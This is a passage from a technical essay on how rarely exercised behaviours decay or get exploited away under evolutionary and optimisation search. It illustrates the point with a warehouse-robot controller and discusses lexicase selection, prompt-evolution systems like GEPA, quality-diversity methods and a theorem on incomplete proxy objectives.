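Take σs = 1 and σm = 0.1, and a trait with r = 0.9 that the context never exercises, so f = 0. Then S = (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. The variance grows by almost 0.01 per generation at first and levels off at about 0.71, where selection removes as much as mutation adds. The expected fitness is (1 + 2 × 0.81 × 0.71)^(−1/2), or about 0.68. Other combinations give these long-run values:

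| | f = 0 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.1 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| r = 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| r = 1 | No balance; 0.22 after 1,000 generations | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

For an equally shared trait, f cancels out of S, so the frequency of the context makes no difference. At the other extreme, with r = 1 and f = 0, there is no selection on the trait, so its variance rises by 0.01 every generation and reaches 10 after 1,000 generations. The expected fitness is then 0.22 and still falling.

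A trait that devotes only a tenth of its expression to ordinary behaviour does slightly better with no exposure to the context than a completely separate trait does when one individual in a hundred meets it (0.68 against 0.64). The real gap is probably wider, because the 0.64 is too high. To get a closed formula, Wang and DuBose replace the sum of the two fitnesses with a single bell-shaped curve, which is accurate only near the best value. When r = 1 and f = 0.01, an individual whose conditional behaviour has failed completely loses only about 1% of its total fitness, but on the curve the loss keeps growing with the error. The curve is exact for the 0.68 and the values for r = 0.5, so those figures are unaffected.

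Wang and DuBose also simulated populations of 1,000 asexual individuals with 20 traits each, and let them evolve for 50 generations without the conditional behaviour. The fitness of that behaviour fell fastest when no trait served both behaviours. Even a loose mixture of shared and separate traits slowed the decline significantly, and a population in which most traits had r near 0.5 preserved even more of that fitness. Exposure to the context made the most difference to traits with little sharing, and the pattern was similar when the whole population encountered the context at intervals.

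Sharing a trait protects so well in this model partly because the same trait value suits both behaviours, so any damage to it harms both. The warehouse robot's grip function may not work this way, because an edit can break its response to low grip without affecting how it handles dry corners.

### Sharing can evolve away

So far r has been constant. When Wang and DuBose let it mutate along with the traits, the conditional behaviour lost fitness faster during the generations when nobody expressed it.

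Whether r rises or falls depends on how much of a trait the ordinary behaviour needs. If it needs much less than it now gets, the trait's role in that behaviour can shrink, which raises r and removes the protection. If it needs much more, r falls and the conditional behaviour no longer gets its proper share. r stabilises only when the ordinary behaviour is already close to its optimum.

Sharing is thus most dependable when the ordinary behaviour has stopped changing. But engineers usually run a search to improve that behaviour, so the firm that wants faster cornering is likely to end the sharing between cornering and wet-floor driving. Overlapping genes also rarely constrained Ostrowski and colleagues' digital organisms for long.

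The closed formula leaves out drift, which Wang and DuBose expect to override the protection in small populations. It also adds the two fitnesses together, so the rates of decay would change if faults in both behaviours did more or less harm in combination than the sum of their separate harms.

### Evidence from rarely used genes

If partial exposure weakens selection, genes that organisms use only in special conditions should carry more harmful variation. Roberts and Josephs (2023), in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, looked for this in thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small plant that geneticists have studied intensively. They collected 24,101 sequencing runs from 306 published studies, covering more than 200 treatments such as heat, cold and drought, and measured how far each gene's activity was confined to particular treatments:

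τ = Σ(1 − x_i/x_max) / (N − 1)

Here x_i is the gene's average activity in treatment i, x_max is its highest average and N is the number of treatments. τ is 0 for a gene that is equally active in every treatment and 1 for a gene that is active in only one.

Roberts and Josephs then compared τ with two records of past selection, each gene's variation among 1,135 natural strains and its divergence from a related species, *Arabidopsis lyrata*. Genes with more specific activity had more protein-altering differences, both within the species and between the two. Rapid adaptation can also produce such differences, but these genes showed no stronger signs of it. The association persisted when they controlled for each gene's overall activity, length, composition and restriction to certain tissues. Controlling for overall activity matters most, since very active genes tend to evolve slowly for other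 reasons.

Laboratory treatments are only a rough guide to how often a context arises in the wild. For example, a gene that responds only to drought may be in use every summer. The data also don't separate f from s, so some of the treatment-specific genes may vary more because the plant can manage without them even in the conditions that switch them on.

Other species show a similar pattern. According to *Epigenetic Mechanisms Underlying Developmental Plasticity in Horned Beetles*, beetle larvae develop into different kinds of males depending on their food, and genes that are more active in one kind have diverged more than genes that the kinds share. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* examines whether genes for cooperation are unusually variable because of social conflict or because the microbe uses them only in some conditions. Non-social genes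 that also appear to be used only in some conditions were unusually variable too, which supports the second explanation. However, the extra variation included mutations that don't alter the protein, which weaker selection on the protein would not directly produce.

### A butterfly without seasons

Oostra, Brakefield and colleagues (2014), in *On the fate of seasonally plastic traits in a rainforest butterfly*, studied a species that had entirely or almost entirely lost the context for its behaviour. Many African butterflies of the genus *Bicyclus* have a wet-season form and a dry-season form. In the savannah species *B. anynana*, larvae that develop in warmth become adults that have large eyespots on their wings and reproduce quickly. Larvae that develop in cooler conditions become camouflaged adults that put off breeding until the rains return. Biologists call this ability to develop differently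 in different environments *plasticity*.

The ancestors of *B. sanaos* left the savannah about 10 million years ago. The species now lives in rainforest, where it appears to breed all year. At the site where the researchers collected their butterflies, the average monthly temperature stays between 25 and 28°C. They raised about 200 larvae at each of three temperatures, 19, 23 and 27°C, and compared the results with an earlier experiment on *B. anynana*.

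Only part of the seasonal response had survived. Eyespot size still depended on temperature, but the share of body mass in the abdomen, a measure of investment in reproduction, did not. In the savannah species, that share had responded to temperature.

A useless response that shared no mechanisms with other responses seems unlikely to have lasted 10 million years by luck. Oostra and colleagues suggest that plasticity might still help where the environment varies a little, or that the same mechanisms might serve other responses, such as coping with daily temperature changes. Forest butterflies with small, dry-season eyespots occasionally turn up, so the old context may be rare rather than absent. The wing response could therefore have survived because f is small but nonzero, because it shares mechanisms with other responses, or both.

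The loss of the other response shows that responses under common control don't always persist together. In *B. anynana*, the same hormones regulate both wing pattern and reproduction during the pupal stage. In a forest where food plants grow all year, a female that held back on reproduction would probably lose offspring, so selection may have favoured breaking the link. The comparison covers only two species. Only 20% of the *B. sanaos* larvae survived to adulthood at 19°C, about half the rate at the higher temperatures, so the adults from this coldest group may not have been typical.

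### Plasticity in environments that change slowly

*How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* (Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues, 2019) describes simulations in which plasticity evolved even though each environment lasted for thousands of generations. By contrast, everything discussed so far suggests that a behaviour deteriorates when its context is absent for a long time.

Their simulated world had ten environments. Each supplied a cue C, which individuals could sense, and each required a particular value of one trait. An individual developed the trait value

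P = a + b·C

where a is a baseline and b is how strongly the individual responds to the cue. One correct pair of values for a and b would suit all ten environments. A stronger response carried a penalty, however, so within any one environment the best individual ignored the cue (b = 0) and had the right baseline.

When the environment changed every 4,000 generations on average, a population of 1,000 did not keep the response. After each change, the population first adapted by altering both a and b, which also made it better suited to environments it had met before. Once its trait values matched the new environment, selection against plasticity removed the response, and the average b fell back to zero. When the environment changed every generation, the full response evolved, although no individual lived in more than one environment and every environment penalised plasticity.

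Rago and colleagues then returned to changes every 4,000 generations but cut the standard deviation of mutations from 0.01 to 0.0001. The response evolved again, though it took much longer. The population no longer had time to lose it before the next change, so selection in each environment refined what had evolved in earlier ones.

Plasticity might have evolved because plastic and non-plastic lineages coexisted long enough to compete across several environments. The researchers tested this with a version that kept only one lineage at a time, so each new mutation either replaced the old type immediately or vanished. They also made mutations even smaller and lengthened each environment to 40,000 generations. Plasticity still evolved, so it does not require competition between lineages.

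Rago and colleagues explain the result through the learning rate, the size of the step a system takes with each example. A network that trains on one example at a time will overfit to the latest one if its steps are too large, but small steps let it average over many. A population can likewise change so much in one environment that it loses its adaptations to the others. How much it changes depends on both how long the environment lasts and how large the mutations are, so a change in one can offset a change in the other.

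This model is closer to the simple balance than it looks, because the ratio u/f in u/(f·s) is roughly the damage that builds up between encounters with the context. In both models, a behaviour is more likely to survive if the population changes little between encounters. A search that makes large edits should therefore bring back its rare contexts more often than one that makes small edits.

The simulations favoured plasticity by using the same response b in each new environment, so adapting to one could prepare the population for the rest. By contrast, a long run of dry trials does not exercise a wet-floor routine. The firm would come closer to the simulated conditions if its controller used a single rule to adjust speed at all levels of grip, and the trials moved among floors with different levels of grip.

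Without the penalty on plasticity, populations in the model always found the full response eventually, and the learning rate affected only how long they took. Studies of real organisms rarely detect such a penalty, though Rago and colleagues point out that unreliable cues would have the same effect.

### Changing goals with common parts

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon deliberately prepared evolving logic circuits, which turn on–off inputs into an on–off output, for other contexts by repeatedly switching between goals that had parts in common. One goal might be to detect that X differs from Y *and* Z differs from W, and the next that X differs from Y *or* Z differs from W. Both goals require the same two comparisons and differ only in how they combine the results.

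*Facilitated Variation* extends this work to new goals, using logic circuits and the folding of RNA molecules. Under a constant goal, evolution produced systems that were highly optimised but poor at generating useful novelty. Under changing goals with shared parts, the genomes retained information about past goals, and small genetic changes could produce large changes in behaviour without breaking the system's structure. These systems were better at meeting goals they had not evolved under, as long as the novelty consisted of new parts or new combinations of parts within the same general scheme.

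*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* shows in a very small system why alternating goals can have this effect. Four numbers, arranged in two rows, turn two inputs into two outputs. The first goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1). If the first row is (a, b), this requires

a + b = 1

Many pairs will do, including (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). The second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1), which requires

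a − b = 1

Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfy both equations, and by the same reasoning the second row must be (0, 1). Each output then depends only on its own input. The system moves towards the solutions to whichever goal is in force, and repeated switching brings it to the one structure that meets both. Biologists call such a structure *modular* because its parts work separately.

A system that always faces the first goal can settle on any pair that adds up to 1, so it can lose the ability to meet the second goal without lowering its score.

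The benefit of changing goals depends on the conditions. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* reports that modularity emerges only when goals change at certain frequencies, and can fail to appear in other types of network. It's also unclear how many natural environments change by recombining the same parts, or how an engineer would design such a series of goals for a neural network. In the warehouse, varying among wet floors, spilled oil and loose gravel might help because all three require judging grip, but a blocked aisle requires a different skill.

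Modularity may not need changing goals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks under selection for high performance and low connection costs. These networks became significantly more modular and adapted more readily than networks selected for performance alone.

But a modular structure doesn't guarantee that rarely used behaviour will last. Kashtan and Alon's circuits needed the same comparisons under every goal, so those comparisons were always under selection. If the firm's search put the whole wet-floor routine into a separate module, edits to cornering would be less likely to damage it, but r would be close to 1, and only the wet trials would show whether the routine still worked.

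## What is lost when many test results become one score

Even if the firm adds wet trials to the search, it may not keep a controller that can handle them. An *aggregate score*, which combines many test results into a single number, shows how well a candidate did overall but not which tests it passed. The firm may therefore discard the only controller that copes with a wet floor because it did badly on other tests.

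Suppose the firm runs four controllers through five tests, where 1 is a pass and 0 a failure:

| Controller | Straight aisle | Tight turn | Heavy load | Ramp | Wet floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

D always moves slowly, so it never skids on the wet floor but misses the time limit in every dry test. If the firm drops D, the lowest scorer, and breeds from the other three, none of them passes the wet test, even though that test made up a fifth of the score. C stays in the population, although A and B each pass every test that C passes.

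Giving the wet test more weight would change the ranking but wouldn't solve the problem. If the wet test counted four times, D would lead 4 points to 3, and a search that kept only the winner would end up with a robot that crawls.

Krawiec, Swan and O'Reilly, in *Behavioral Program Synthesis*, call this loss of information an evaluation bottleneck. They work on genetic programming, which evolves programs to meet a set of tests. One standard exercise, the 6-bit multiplexer, has 64 tests with yes-or-no answers, so programs can give 2⁶⁴ patterns of answers. The usual score has only 65 values, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ patterns share the score of 32. Krawiec and colleagues add that programs often evolve to pass the easiest tests first, which can lead to programs that small changes no longer improve.

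### One test at a time

*Lexicase selection* chooses parents by applying tests one at a time, without adding up the results (Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector, 2019, *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*). For each new parent, the algorithm shuffles the tests and applies the first one to the whole population, keeping only the candidates with the best result. It then applies the next test to the survivors, and so on until one candidate is left. If several survive all the tests, it picks one of them at random.

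In the firm's table, the wet test comes first in one shuffle out of five, and when it does, D becomes the parent. Any other first test removes D. If the heavy load comes first, A wins, and if the ramp comes first, B wins. If the straight aisle or the tight turn comes first, A, B and C remain. The wet test can't separate them because all three fail it, so A wins if the load comes before the ramp, and B wins otherwise. Over many selections, A and B each supply 40% of the parents, D supplies 20% and C none.

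Genetic programming usually chooses parents by *tournament selection*, which draws a few candidates at random and takes the one with the best total. With two draws from this population, D becomes a parent only if both draws are D, which has a 1 in 16 chance.

Lexicase selection chooses a specialist less often when fewer of the tests cover its context. With 99 dry tests and one wet test, D would win only one selection in a hundred. But a search that picks 1,000 parents per generation would still select D about ten times, which is probably enough for its line to survive.

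Helmuth and colleagues call a candidate like D, which does well on some tests but has a poor total, a *specialist*. The contrast is sharper when the tests measure the size of an error. In their example, a generalist makes errors of 7, 12 and 8.5 on three tests, a total of 27.5. A specialist gets one test almost exactly right, with an error of 0.01, but makes an error of 103 on another and crashes on the third, which adds a penalty of 1,000,000. Ranking by total error puts the specialist far behind, although it may contain a nearly correct piece of the solution.

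Such programs had mattered in an earlier run. One generation contained 45 correct programs, all children of the same parent. That parent ranked in the worst quarter of its generation by total error, and the grandparent ranked almost last in its own.

To find out whether this was typical, Helmuth and colleagues evolved populations of 1,000 programs on eight problems derived from introductory programming textbooks. Lexicase selection took 7.9% of its parents from the worse half of the population by total error, compared with 3.3% for tournament selection. They then removed the programs with the worst totals before each round of selection, varying the share they kept from 90% to 10%. The more programs they removed, the fewer lexicase runs found a solution, and this relationship was statistically significant on all eight problems. Tournament selection showed no significant relationship on any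 of them.

Removing programs also tended to make the population less varied, which alone could explain why fewer runs succeeded. On one problem, though, the population became more varied as the filter tightened, and lexicase selection still succeeded in fewer runs. This suggests that the low-scoring programs were useful for more than the variety they added.

A faster method may do as well as lexicase selection on some problems. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) studied symbolic regression, in which programs are formulas that must fit a set of data. They combined tournament selection with *down-sampling*, which scores each generation on a random tenth of the training cases. Over 30 runs per setting, this performed about as well as down-sampled *ε-lexicase selection*, a version that also keeps candidates close to the best on each case.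 The tournament method took about 40% less time.

Down-sampling helps specialists because a small sample sometimes contains only cases they are good at. If the firm drew one test per generation, D would be the best controller whenever it drew the wet floor. But the whole population faces the same sample, so D's lineage would also have to survive the generations tested on dry floors, when it would be the worst. Geiger and colleagues note that random samples can leave out important cases for several generations. They limit their conclusion to symbolic regression and cite work in which lexicase selection remained ahead in program synthesis. Helmuth and colleagues suggest a possible reason for such a difference. A program with branches can treat different inputs differently, which may make specialists more important than they are among formulas.

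### Making easy tests count for less

*Implicit fitness sharing* keeps a single total but divides the reward for each test among the candidates that pass it. If n(t) is the number of candidates that pass test t, the score of candidate p is

f(p) = Σ 1/n(t), summed over the tests that p passes

Three controllers pass the straight aisle and the tight turn, so each of them gets a third of a point per test. Only one controller passes each of the other three tests, and it gets a full point. A and B now score 1.67, D scores 1 and C scores 0.67. If the firm again drops the lowest scorer, it removes C and keeps D.

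This protection weakens as specialists become more common. If D had a twin, each would get half a point and fall behind C. It also depends on how many easy tests the firm includes. Two more dry tests that A, B and C all pass would raise C's score to 1.33, and D would be last again.

*Automatic Derivation of Search Objectives for Test-Based Genetic Programming* (Krawiec and Liskowski, 2015) reduces the influence of such near-duplicates. In each generation, its method groups tests that have similar columns in the pass/fail table, and a candidate's average within each group becomes a separate objective. The straight aisle and the tight turn have identical columns here, so they always fall into the same group, and any number of similar tests could join them without outweighing the rest.

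Selection then favours candidates that no other candidate *dominates*, which means doing at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. If the method forms four groups, the wet floor has one to itself and no controller dominates D. With only two groups, the closest fit puts the wet floor together with the heavy load and the ramp, because a single controller passed each of them:

| Controller | Straight aisle and tight turn | Heavy load, ramp and wet floor |
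|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.33 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.33 |

A and B now dominate D because averaging within a group has again hidden the wet test. Krawiec and Liskowski recognise that grouping can create dominance that was not there before, and accept this to keep the number of objectives small. The wet test is especially likely to be hidden this way, because tests that almost every candidate fails have similar columns and are therefore likely to be grouped together, whatever skills they require.

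The method still did well on 15 tasks involving logic functions and small algebras. Krawiec and Liskowski ran each setting 30 times and ranked the methods by how often they found a perfect program. With populations of 500, derived objectives had an average rank of 1.93, fitness sharing 2.20 and conventional scoring 3.36. Random groups of tests averaged 2.50, so some of the improvement over conventional scoring may come from having several objectives, whatever they contain.

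Krawiec and Liskowski also found that the populations filled up with programs that did well on one group and badly on the others. In one task, the program must decide whether one three-digit binary number is smaller than another. A program can handle a quarter of the 64 tests with a few instructions that check for one particular pair of leading digits, without being any closer to a full solution.

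Their remedy was to multiply the group scores, which rewards balance. In a new comparison of six methods, the best version of this had an average rank of 1.70 with populations of 500, against 3.63 for the original. It would not help the firm keep D, however, because D fails both tests in the straight-aisle group and so its product is zero. Specialists therefore helped in the programming exercises but hindered in the logic and algebra tasks, at least when selection did not encourage all-round performance. The studies differ in both tasks and methods, so it isn't clear which accounts for the contrast.

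### Per-task selection in language-model systems

GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a system that evolves the prompts given to language models, uses a simpler form of the same idea. For each task in a validation set, it lists the candidates with the best score so far. It removes any candidate that another one dominates, then picks a parent at random from the rest, with each candidate's probability proportional to the number of tasks on which it is best or tied for best.

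This rule removes C from the firm's controllers. A and B are each best or tied on three tests and D on one, so their selection probabilities are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. D's probability is slightly lower than the one in five it has under lexicase selection, because A and B also receive credit for the easy tests they share.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule with two that use the average score, keeping the rest of the system the same. They tested one small open model, Qwen3 8B, on four benchmarks. Its mean score with the original prompts was 48.84. Always choosing the candidate with the best average raised the mean by 6.05 points, a *beam search* that kept the four best candidates raised it by 5.11, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12.44. On a benchmark for following instructions, always choosing the best average lowered the score from 36.90 to 30.44. Four benchmarks and one model are a narrow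 basis for a general claim, but the gap is large.

Averages still matter at two other points in GEPA. A new candidate must first beat its parent's average on a small batch of tasks, so a child that passes the wet-floor test but fails several dry tests that its parent passed may never enter the pool. At the end, the system returns the candidate with the highest average, as *AdaGEPA* (2026) also describes. The firm would receive A or B, and D would have served only as a possible parent. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) uses a version of GEPA that returns several of the undominated candidates instead. *optimize_anything* (2026) applies the selection rule to any kind of text and can compare candidates on separate metrics as well as separate tasks.

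*SEPO* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also applies lexicase selection to prompt optimisation. Its system picks four out of every five parents by lexicase selection and the rest at random. It adds a new prompt to its archive if the prompt has a higher total than its parent, is shorter, or solves a training example that no archived prompt solves.

This last condition proved useful in a run on sorting words alphabetically. A rule telling the model to check its own answer had made it repeat itself endlessly on some examples. The next edit removed that rule, fixing five examples and breaking five others, so the total stayed at 32 out of 50. A search that accepted only higher totals would have rejected the new prompt. SEPO kept it because it solved an example that no other archived prompt could, and it became the run's final prompt.

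When Ma and colleagues removed both the archive and lexicase selection, and always edited the best prompt, mean accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 61.1% to 56.4%. Most of the 4.7-point difference came from keeping several lines of prompts and returning to them. Ma and colleagues describe the average gain from lexicase selection itself as modest.

A candidate that leads on some task is not necessarily the best one to improve. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that evolve by changing the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. Each agent in four pools of four evolved agents produced three children by the same procedure. The highest-scoring agent did not produce the largest average improvement in any pool. Three existing selection rules, including GEPA's, picked the most improvable parent 17.5% and 8.8% of the time on general tasks, compared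 with 25% for a random choice. They did much better on coding tasks, at 59.5% and 55.7%.

These rates come from a dozen children per pool. They also compare each child with its own parent, which makes it easier for a weak parent to rank first. A stronger agent's children might improve less and still be better. But the results give little support to the assumption that current scores, averaged or separate, reliably show where further search will be productive.

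Forbidding losses is not a simple solution either. Wang and colleagues found that GEPA's agents still fail some tasks they used to solve, and tried a stricter rule for admitting candidates. The rule required a higher average and allowed only a small average loss on individual tasks. The number of pools that retained their best candidate fell from fifteen to six, partly because the rule kept fewer candidates.

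### Keeping candidates because they behave differently

All these methods still require a test that the specialist passes. *Novelty search* drops the score and selects candidates for behaving unlike the others.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who devised the method, published their best-known experiments in 2011. They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where the shortest line to the exit runs into dead ends, and the correct route first leads away from it. A conventional search scored each controller by how close to the exit the robot finished. Novelty search ignored the exit and scored a controller x by

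ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(b(x), b(yᵢ))

Here b(x) is the robot's final position, and y₁ to yₖ are the k candidates that finished nearest to it, out of the current population and an archive of earlier candidates. A robot that stops where many others have stopped scores badly. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, while the conventional search solved it in 3.

The walls helped novelty search by limiting the places where a robot could finish. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places to stop without getting near the exit, and novelty search rarely succeeded.

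Stanley's group had noticed something similar on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose a favourite from a screen of images, the site produced mutated copies, and other visitors could continue from any published result. Visitors bred recognisable faces, skulls and cars this way, often from ancestors that looked nothing like them, as when a car descended from an alien face.

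Brian Woolley and Stanley then used some of these images as fixed targets. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm but scored each new image by its similarity to the target. The searches failed to reproduce images that visitors had found without looking for them. The algorithm was capable of producing these images, so the score must have led it away from the necessary intermediate steps. Another score might succeed, since the outcome also depends on how one measures similarity between images. Picbreeder's visitors also selected images, but they kept what they found interesting, and their interests changed with what they saw.

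*Quality-diversity* methods return to a single score but use it only to compare candidates that behave similarly. The best-known, MAP-Elites, by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the highest scorer in each cell. If the grid is divided by speed, for example, a slow controller competes only with other slow controllers.

Such an archive can prepare a robot for contexts that were never in the search. Antoine Cully, Clune and their colleagues used MAP-Elites to collect about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. They sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground and scored them by speed, all in simulation with an undamaged robot. When they later damaged a leg, the robot tried gaits from the archive and in under two minutes found one that worked. Because they had sorted the gaits by foot contact, the archive contained,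 for each leg, fast gaits that hardly used it.

### The choice of behaviour description

The six-legged robot did well because the researchers sorted its gaits by foot contact, which was relevant to leg damage. If they had sorted the gaits by body height, the archive might have kept only gaits that relied on all six legs. A behaviour description can therefore leave things out, as a fitness measure can, and candidates that differ only in what the description omits still compete on score.

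*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) describes a system in which language models rewrite programs that shorten prompts. Its archive is a grid of 48 cells that sorts the programs by the complexity of their code and by how far they compress a text. Each cell keeps only the highest-scoring program. If a program preserved the meaning of legal texts unusually well but had an ordinary overall score, a higher-scoring program of similar complexity and compression would replace it, because the grid does not sort programs by the kind of text they handle well.

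If the warehouse firm sorted controllers by average speed, D would have its own cell because it is very slow, and the archive would keep it even if the firm never ran a wet trial. The archive would not protect the firm's original controller, which slows down only when it detects wheel slip, because on dry floors it shares a cell with controllers that have lost that routine.

One reply is to let an algorithm learn the description from data, so that nobody has to guess which differences will matter. Cully later developed a system that records a robot's sensor readings, trains a neural network to compress them into a few numbers, and sorts the archive by those numbers. Differences that no designer would have listed can then affect the sorting, provided they account for enough of the variation in the recordings for the network to preserve them.

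Krawiec and colleagues record every intermediate value a program computes and train a decision tree, a simple learned set of yes-or-no rules, to predict the correct answers from these values. If a small tree predicts them well, the program has probably computed something useful, even if its own output is wrong. For example, a program that sorts a list has completed a sensible first step toward finding its median, but a search that scores only the final output would probably discard it.

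Learned descriptions answer part of the objection because they depend less on a designer's foresight, but they still depend on the contexts in which the candidates run. On a dry floor, a controller with an intact slip routine produces the same recordings as one without it, so no method of compressing the recordings could tell the two apart. Comparing the code would reveal the difference, but also many others that never affect what the robot does.

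### Turning specialists into one controller

Keeping D in the population does not give the firm a robot that is fast on dry floors and careful on wet ones. Helmuth and colleagues point out that a program that passes every test is by definition a generalist, but they leave open how evolution builds such programs from specialists.

GEPA has an optional step for this purpose in systems with several prompts, each for a different part of the job. It finds two lines of descent that have improved different prompts and combines the better version of each. The step raised GPT-4.1 Mini's mean score on six benchmarks from 65.22 to 66.36 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.85 to 52.40. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that their settings made the smaller model combine prompts before its lines of descent had become different enough.

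Changes can also have different effects together than they do separately. Wang and colleagues studied eight evolved agents, adding two of each agent's changes separately to the original agent. In one case on general tasks, one change raised the original's success rate from 27.4% to 34.4% and the other raised it to 32.0%, but the complete evolved agent reached only 32.6%. In a coding agent, the two changes lowered the success rate from 69.9% to 69.1% and 68.0% when tested alone, but the complete agent reached 72.6%. The complete agent did better than either change by itself in six of the eight cases.

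For the warehouse, much depends on which part of the code produces the useful behaviour. If D crawls because of a single speed limit, giving that limit to A would make A crawl too. The firm could install both controllers and switch between them, but the robot would have to recognise a wet floor before choosing D. The five tests did not select for that ability.

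## When selection exploits what the measure leaves out

A wet-floor routine can decay because damage to it doesn't lower the score, or disappear because too few trials require it. A search can also make a controller steadily worse on wet floors because each step that does so raises its score on dry ones. The needless braking on polished concrete was a small example, since the score rose once the routine was gone. If the two kinds of driving compete for the same resources, the search can keep shifting resources away from wet-floor driving, which isn't scored, until none are left.

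Unlike decay, exploitation increases as the search improves. Neutral damage becomes fixed at the rate u, however many candidates the firm evaluates. But a search that evaluates more candidates, or uses a better proposer, will find more of the edits that raise the score while harming something it doesn't measure.

*Goodhart's law* covers this and several related problems. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, and is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This can happen because the measure leaves out something that matters, or because it includes everything but is very noisy, and these faults need different remedies.

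### A proxy that mentions only some attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a theorem about omission. They describe the state of the world by L numbers, s₁ to s_L, called attributes. Each attribute is something a person values, and it has a lower bound bᵢ. Three functions complete the model:

- The true utility U(s) is what the person wants. It increases with every attribute.
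- The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states are possible. C also increases with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up part of a common limit.
- The proxy is what the optimiser maximises. It increases with each attribute it mentions, but it mentions only J of them, where J is less than L.

The optimiser starts from an initial state and moves through possible states. The model's only assumption is that the optimiser eventually raises the proxy to its highest possible value, so the result applies to any method that does this, including selection.

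Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first show that if the process settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, reducing it a little would lower C and make room to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

The final state may still be good, because the gains in the mentioned attributes could outweigh the losses. The main theorem rules this out if we also assume that, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are possible and worth at least u is *compact*, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you go far enough in any direction, you reach states that are either impossible or worth less than u.

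If the condition holds, then for any proxy, any attribute k that it omits, and any level u, however low, there is a threshold B such that fully optimising the proxy brings the true utility down to u or less whenever the lower bound of k is below B. If the condition fails, at least one proxy that omits an attribute lacks this guarantee.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but they score only the first two. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same eventually happens with any other pair of attributes.

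### Two attributes and a budget

Suppose the warehouse controller has 20 milliseconds of computing time for each decision. Let x be the quality of its driving on dry floors and y the quality on wet ones, and suppose each extra point of quality doubles the computing time needed. The budget is then

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The firm values x + y but scores only x, and y cannot fall below 0. These formulas come from *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical analysis of the theorem, which uses happiness and beauty as the two attributes.

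The firm starts with x = y = 3, which uses 16 of the 20 milliseconds. The search can first spend the four spare milliseconds on dry-floor driving, but after that it has to take time from the wet-floor routine:

| Stage | Dry floors (x) | Wet floors (y) | True value (x + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare time used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Wet-floor routine reduced | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Reduced further | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
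| Wet-floor routine at its minimum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The score, x, rises at every stage. The true value rises at first but ends well below where it started. The last step lowers wet-floor quality by one point and raises dry-floor quality by only 0.08. The best possible controller would have a quality of about 3.32 on each type of floor, for a total of 6.64.

The lower bound on y limits the damage here. If y could fall to −10, meaning a robot that does far more harm on wet floors than one with no skill there, x would be 4.32 and the total −5.68. Because x can never exceed 4.32, the total would keep falling with y if y had no lower bound.

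A real search would probably stop well before this. Reducing y from −9 to −10 raises x by only about 0.00007, and no warehouse trial could detect a gain that small. The theorem assumes an optimiser that pursues every improvement, whereas drift and noisy trials keep selection from acting on the smallest ones. But most of the damage in the table comes from gains that a search could plausibly detect.

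### When the attributes do not compete

Suppose instead that the wet-floor routine runs on its own processor, so that x and y each have a separate limit of 4. As a single constraint, this is

C(x, y) = max(x − 4, y − 4) ≤ 0

Cutting the wet-floor routine no longer frees any time for dry-floor driving. This violates the condition that C must increase with every attribute. At x = 4 and y = 3, for example, C is 0, and it stays at 0 if y rises or falls a little. The compactness condition still holds, so the lack of competition for time is enough by itself to keep the theorem from applying.

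The score is now highest at x = 4, whatever the value of y, so what happens to y depends on damage, drift and shared components.

Competition can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Moving one unit from x to y subtracts one point from the true value and adds two, so the proxy and the true value rise together without limit. The compactness condition fails here, but if the proxy were x, moving one unit from y to x would lower the true value by one point. So when the condition fails, some incomplete proxies are safe and others may still be harmful.

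Neth has two objections to compactness as an explanation of why proxies fail. First, it does not guarantee harm unless the lower bounds are low enough. A firm that started at x = y = 2, with a true value of 4, would finish at 4.25 and be better off. Second, the condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, but proxies can clearly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

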